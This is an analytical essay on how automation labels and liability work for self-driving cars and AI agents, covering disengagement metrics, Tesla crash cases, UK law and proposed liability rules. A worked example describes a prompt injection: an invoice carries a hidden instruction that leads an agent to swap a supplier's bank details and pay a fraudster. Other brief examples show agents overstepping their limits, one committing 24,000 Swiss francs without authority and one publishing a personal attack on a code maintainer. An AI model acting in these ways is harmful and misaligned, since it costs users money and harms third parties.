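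The media nevertheless ranked companies by miles per disengagement. For 2019 the Chinese company Baidu came first, with six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one per 18,050. Waymo had one per 13,219 miles, but over about 1.45 million miles of driving. With only six events, Baidu's true average could plausibly have been from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, so its lead was weak evidence that its cars disengaged less often than Waymo's.

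A company can also improve its figure by choosing easier roads. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 1,000 miles in a city centre and every 20,000 miles in a suburb:

| Where the car drives 100,000 miles | Expected disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Half in the city, half in the suburb | 52.5 | About 1,900 |
| One-tenth in the city, the rest in the suburb | 14.5 | About 6,900 |

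The second company appears more than three times as good with the same car, even though both may have reported honestly. This makes deliberate manipulation hard to detect, and there is little public evidence of it. The clearer problem is that a company looks better on a count of takeovers if it discourages them, even though a test driver who is unsure should take over.

The California DMV's new monthly reports reduce some of this discretion, because a company cannot decide afterwards that a hard-braking event was unimportant. The choice of roads still affects the totals, and a company could tune its software to brake just below the reporting limit, but such tuning would be easier to find in recorded data than a judgement about what might have happened if the driver had waited.

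Companies can also exploit performance reports by choosing a convenient comparison. Tesla told the CPUC that a driver using FSD is seven times less likely to have an accident. According to Lambert, the company's website compares its figure with an estimated average for the United States. That average includes old cars, while Tesla's figure covers fairly new cars with a person supervising. Drivers can also switch FSD off when conditions look difficult. The claim may accurately compare crash rates, but it does not show how much of the difference the software caused.

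### Redacted crash reports

NHTSA has required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 features. A company can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Tesla has routinely withheld these from the public data, arguing that competitors could learn from them.

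NHTSA still receives the full report, but outsiders cannot tell from the public version whether a Tesla drove into a stationary car or another driver hit it from behind. The insurance institute's researchers needed the written accounts of Level 4 crashes to judge which ones people would have reported to the police. When Tesla opposed Waymo's reporting proposal, it suggested that the CPUC could consult NHTSA's crash reports instead, but the public versions would be a poor substitute.

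NHTSA's latest change, in June 2025, narrowed the Level 2 crashes that companies must report to those involving a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash only because the car was towed away.

### Why the labels were easy to exploit

The company that has to obey the rules also chooses the label, which depends on an intention that outsiders cannot observe. In California, almost all of the duties begin at Level 3. The Cybercab inquiry concerns a related problem, since Tesla itself decided which federal standards applied to the car.

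Competition does little to stop companies from using a high automation label with customers and investors and a low one with regulators. Customers and investors reward a company for sounding close to full automation, while telling a regulator the same thing brings the burden of a permit system. The company can often use both labels without lying directly, because "full self-driving" may describe its plan and "Level 2" its current product.

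### Similar cases outside driving

There are fewer clear examples of companies doing this with AI agents. No law yet places more duties on a company whose agent is at Level 4 rather than Level 3 on Feng's scale, so companies have little reason to understate the level. Frontier labs do have duties that begin at certain thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves and can revise them openly.

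DoNotPay sold a subscription service under a flattering name, "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The case resembles California's action over Tesla's marketing, although DoNotPay's product was closer to a chatbot than to an agent.

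Many agent makers say that users are responsible for what the agent does. This is not deceptive if the company is equally clear that the agent needs supervision. A closer parallel to Tesla would be a company that sells an agent as able to work alone while its terms require the user to watch it. Staufer and colleagues found browser agents that gave users little opportunity to intervene, but proving a mismatch would require comparing each product's controls and marketing with its terms, which nobody seems to have done systematically.

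European data protection law has long given companies a reason to add a human approver who simply agrees with the computer, because it restricts important decisions based *solely* on automated processing. The EU's data protection authorities warned years ago that companies could not escape the rule by fabricating human involvement. In 2023 the EU's highest court went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

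New York City requires employers to publish a bias audit if their hiring software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, but employers decide for themselves whether their software meets that test. Researchers who checked 391 employers in 2024 found only 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer could conclude that it needed no audit if it considered its recruiters to be in charge.

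A similar rule for agents would be easy to avoid. Suppose a law required an outside audit of any agent that makes payments without human approval. The company with the invoice agent could avoid the audit by giving its clerk a button that approves all of the day's 95 payments at once, although the clerk might not have read a single invoice. People might also approve payments without checking them properly even if the company did not intend it. Anthropic's testers saw each command separately and still approved most of the dangerous ones.

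### Possible remedies

Widen and Koopman, in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, want states to classify FSD by its actual capabilities rather than Tesla's label. Their JURIST article also considers how people use it, citing videos of customers who treated the test version as if it could drive alone. Observed use is harder to manipulate than intent, but a regulator who relies on it can end up blaming a company for misuse the company tried to prevent. Videos that people choose to post are also a poor sample. A regulator would do better with records from the driver-monitoring cameras of a whole fleet, but would still get the evidence only after the product was on the road.

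Another remedy is to audit the label before the product goes on sale, as Britain's system does. Besides reviewing the kind of public statements that California's DMV may now consider, an auditor could question the company directly, such as by asking whether it plans for any later version of the same software to drive unsupervised, with a penalty for a false answer. Tesla's letters would have been much easier to interpret if the DMV had required an answer to that question. However, an audit like this requires skilled staff, who would have to repeat it after major updates.

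Raising duties gradually would give companies less reason to choose the lower label. Tesla has already accepted part of this idea, telling the CPUC that it did not oppose reasonable rules on driver training and on telling passengers that a Level 2 system might drive them. Requiring trip and crash reports from commercial fleets would be a modest further step. Tesla's objection about cost is somewhat persuasive for an individual driver who uses FSD while working for Uber, but much less so for a company that runs its own fleet and already collects the data. Gradual duties create more boundaries to argue about, but a company gains less by cheating at each one.

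For agents, a regulator could base the steps on something measurable, such as how much money an agent can send in a day without approval. It would also have to decide when an approval counts. For example, it could give the company credit for a human approver only if that person catches most of a set of planted errors.

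## Who is liable as the human's role shrinks

If a clerk approves 95 payments with one click and one of them is wrong, the company can blame the clerk, who had little chance of preventing the mistake. A similar problem arises in driving law. After an ordinary crash, the victim claims against the driver, whose insurer usually pays, and the police may prosecute the driver. When the car was driving itself, it is less clear who should pay and whom, if anyone, the state should punish.

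### Britain's insurers pay first

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident in Great Britain while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A cyclist with a broken leg, for example, deals only with the insurer, which has the money and expertise to argue with a carmaker about software. Victims who were partly at fault receive less, as they would after any other crash.

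Under the second part of the 2024 Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the vehicle is driven while an authorised feature is driving it. For example, if the car runs a red light, the user-in-charge is not guilty of that offence.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the protection covers only the driving, not the driver's condition or qualifications, so a drunk user-in-charge can still be prosecuted. It can continue briefly after the person takes over if the car has left them in a situation that a careful and competent driver could not have rescued. It ends if the person ignores a request to take over until the time allowed runs out. Switching the feature on in a car in an obviously dangerous state is also an offence.

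SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that the company responsible for the driving is the *authorised self-driving entity*, whose name the government must publish in a register. Courts have not yet tested this arrangement because the full system is not due until the second half of 2027.

### The Tesla verdict in Florida

The United States has no such national scheme, so juries often divide responsibility. The best-known case concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 feature. One night in April 2019, George McGee was using it on a rural road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His Model S ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

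Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause. He had pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road, and both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla's design had made inattention likely. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the evidence:

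- Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software also let them use it on two-lane county roads.
- In three months of ownership, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often got it back by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again.
- The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but gave no audible warning and did not brake.

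Tesla replied that the driver of a Level 2 car decides when to use its features, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. But under Florida law a defect only has to be a substantial factor in causing the injury, so Judge Beth Bloom let a jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that a driver suing over his own injuries would have received nothing in most states with the same division of fault. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so McGee's carelessness did not bar their claim against Tesla.

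Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and there were no reports of a ruling by early December. The amount could fall even if Tesla loses the appeal. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its share of the compensation. Michigan Public (2025) calculated that this would reduce the total to $172 million. The victims' side says the limit is three times the full $129 million in compensation, so the whole award stands.

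Several outside groups want the appeal court to go further. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury mainly blamed the driver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) objects that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard. The foundation's point about proportion is reasonable, but McGee's car had recorded 23 strikeouts in three months, so the jury could blame him for looking away and still conclude that Tesla knew drivers like him would do so.

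The case is good evidence that a Level 2 label does not by itself protect a manufacturer from liability, but weaker evidence of how other courts will rule, because it is one verdict under one state's law.

Nobody aboard a driverless taxi can share the blame. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver. Officers can now give the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, but the notice doesn't determine who must compensate an injured person, who still has to claim against the company.

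### Blaming the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator, who may have had very little control, absorbs the moral and legal blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft.

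The prosecution after Uber's fatal crash in Tempe fits her argument fairly well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had been streaming a television programme, so she deserved some blame. But although Uber had removed the second operator and rarely checked the camera footage, only the remaining operator faced a criminal charge.

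Tesla used the same defence in other Autopilot cases, with some success. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash, in which the driver had been drinking. The Benavides jury accepted the defence only in part.

Elish's argument applies more strongly to a clerk than to McGee, who chose to speed and to reach for his phone. The employer decides how many payments the clerk must approve and what the screen shows. If the clerk misses one wrong payment among 2,000, as people in that position predictably do, the employer arguably made the larger mistake.

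### Moving liability by level

Soder, Smakman and colleagues developed their autonomy levels for Interface partly to decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. As an agent becomes more autonomous, its user has less control over what it does.
2. Liability should fall on whoever is best placed to control the agent and prevent harm.
3. Liability should therefore move from users to developers as the level rises.

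At Levels 1 and 2 the user would be mainly liable, and at Level 5 the developer would bear much more of the liability. Interface is inconsistent about Level 3, where its summary says responsibility starts to shift but its main text leaves it with the user. Interface also suggests that *strict liability*, which applies even to someone who took reasonable care, might suit Level 5 agents.

The first premise is true of a passenger in a driverless taxi, who cannot change how it drives, but much less true of a company that can reset its agent's permissions in an afternoon. If the company with the invoice agent dismisses the clerk, it chooses to give up control. The agent's level then rises and, under the conclusion, liability moves to the developer, even though the developer has changed nothing.

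Interface anticipates this problem and says that users should still be liable for choosing an agent carelessly or failing to oversee it. That is sensible, but it means the agent's level of autonomy alone cannot determine who is liable.

The second premise is a good rule of thumb but not a general principle of law. Interface itself gives the example of a dog owner who took every precaution and is still liable for a bite. Employers are likewise liable for many of their employees' mistakes, whether or not they could have prevented them. Courts and legislatures also consider who profits from an activity and who can most easily insure it.

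The British precedent is also weaker than the proposal needs. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the single threshold is whether a vehicle satisfies the self-driving test for a given place and set of circumstances, although Interface describes both British Acts as using levels of autonomy. The 2024 Act also protects the user-in-charge, whereas Interface says at one point that users are liable when they are "in charge". Responsibility moves only after the government has authorised the vehicle and a named company has agreed to answer for it, and AI agents have no such authorisation system.

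An agent's permissions also come from several parties. The company that trains the model decides which requests it refuses. The integrator, which builds the model into a product, chooses its tools and default approvals. The customer then connects the product to a mailbox and a bank account. Interface groups the first two as "developers" and would often hold them jointly responsible. A victim could then claim compensation without working out which developer made the mistake. But the developers would still have to divide the compensation between them, and the agent's level doesn't show which of them granted the permission that caused the harm.

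### Judging the harmful step

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts examine the step that caused the harm instead of grading the agent. They would use the agent's log to answer four questions:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of sub-goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and the permissions it had received?
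- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one, without asking for confirmation?

When an agent pursues the user's goal in a way the user never approved, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, who chooses how to do a job. A client is generally not liable for a contractor's methods. But an AI agent has no money of its own, so liability would usually pass to the developer or to the business that deployed it without adequate limits.

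Yao compares an agent that replaces its goal with another one to an employee on a "frolic", a legal term for abandoning the employer's work to pursue something else. The user would then owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He told the organisers he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. In Yao's view, asking for access did not authorise a five-figure commitment. The developer or deployer may be liable if the agent had no spending cap or confirmation step, but the user would share the blame if he had knowingly given it general authority to make contracts.

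This approach handles changing permissions better than a fixed level does, but it depends heavily on the log, which the company facing the claim often controls. Yao wants courts to treat missing or altered records as evidence against whoever was responsible for keeping them. The Benavides case supports that precaution. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 after the company denied having certain crash data that an outside researcher then recovered.

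The contractor comparison is imperfect because people usually hire contractors for skills they lack and can sue them if the work is bad. A company that sets a vague goal for its agent should not escape responsibility merely because it left the methods open. Yao's rule on general authority limits this problem, but courts would have to decide how specific a user's consent must be. The proposal is also untested in practice, and Yao acknowledges that users may come to approve confirmation prompts automatically.

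### What existing law already covers

Victims of an agent's mistakes can already sue a business for negligence if it failed to take reasonable care, or a manufacturer if its product was defective. The contract often matters most in disputes between a customer and a supplier.

Courts have also been unwilling to treat software as separately responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger misinformed about bereavement fares by its website's chatbot. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California's AB 316 has since barred a similar argument. As Yao explains, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on its autonomy as a complete defence, though they can still dispute that they caused the harm or were at fault.

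The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. If the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, a court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Developers also remain liable for defects they introduce through later updates.

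The directive would help someone whose agent wiped family photographs, if recovering or replacing them costs money. It gives the company with the invoice agent almost nothing, because only individuals can claim and the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that tort law needs targeted changes, not a new system. He compares the difficulty of tracing an agent's mistake to medical negligence cases, in which courts often cannot be sure whether better treatment would have helped. The comparison is persuasive for physical injuries but less reassuring for small financial losses, since few people will hire experts to examine a model over a few thousand pounds.

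### One wrong payment under two rules

Suppose the company has left its invoice agent with permission to edit supplier records. A fraudster sends an invoice for £4,800 in the name of a regular supplier, with a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank details. The agent edits the record and pays the fraudster. The company still owes the real supplier its money, so it is £4,800 short.

The agent could be classified at Levels 1–2 or at Level 4 on Interface's scale, given the same facts. The company would bear the loss at Levels 1–2, while the developer would bear much of it at Level 4.

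The company had set a goal, the edit and the transfer were steps toward it, and the agent had access to both systems. The agent also made an irreversible payment to a new account without asking. Under Yao's rule, these facts point to the contractor comparison, so liability depends on who left out the confirmation. The company's lawyers could argue instead that the hidden instruction replaced the company's goal, which would make the developer strictly liable.

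The table compares the likely results in three versions of the case, assuming a court accepts the contractor comparison.

| What went wrong | Liability by level | Liability by interaction |
|---|---|---|
| The product had no confirmation step for new bank details | Company at Levels 1–2, mostly the developer at Level 4 | Mostly the developer |
| The company knowingly switched the confirmation off | The developer's share may rise, because the user now has less control | Mostly the company |
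| The clerk confirmed the change on a screen that didn't show the new account number | Mostly the company, because a person approved it | Shared, because the clerk had no real chance to check |

The interaction rule gives better answers in all three cases. A developer should not pay more because a customer disabled a safeguard, and a company should not be able to blame a clerk who could not see the account number. Interface could reach similar results through its caveats about careless users and adequate oversight, but the results would then depend mostly on those caveats. The level rule is cheaper to apply, which matters when the whole dispute is worth £4,800.

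In practice, liability would probably depend first on the contract. If the contract caps the integrator's liability at a year's fees of £3,000, the company loses at least £1,800 even if the product was plainly defective.

Interface also suggests copying the British system, in which an insurer pays promptly and recovers the money later. This suits cars because owners must already insure them and the victim is often a stranger. Users of AI agents have no general duty to buy insurance, and the victim in this case is the company that chose the agent. Compulsory insurance would do more for outsiders, such as the software maintainer in another of Yao's cases who reported that an agent published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code.
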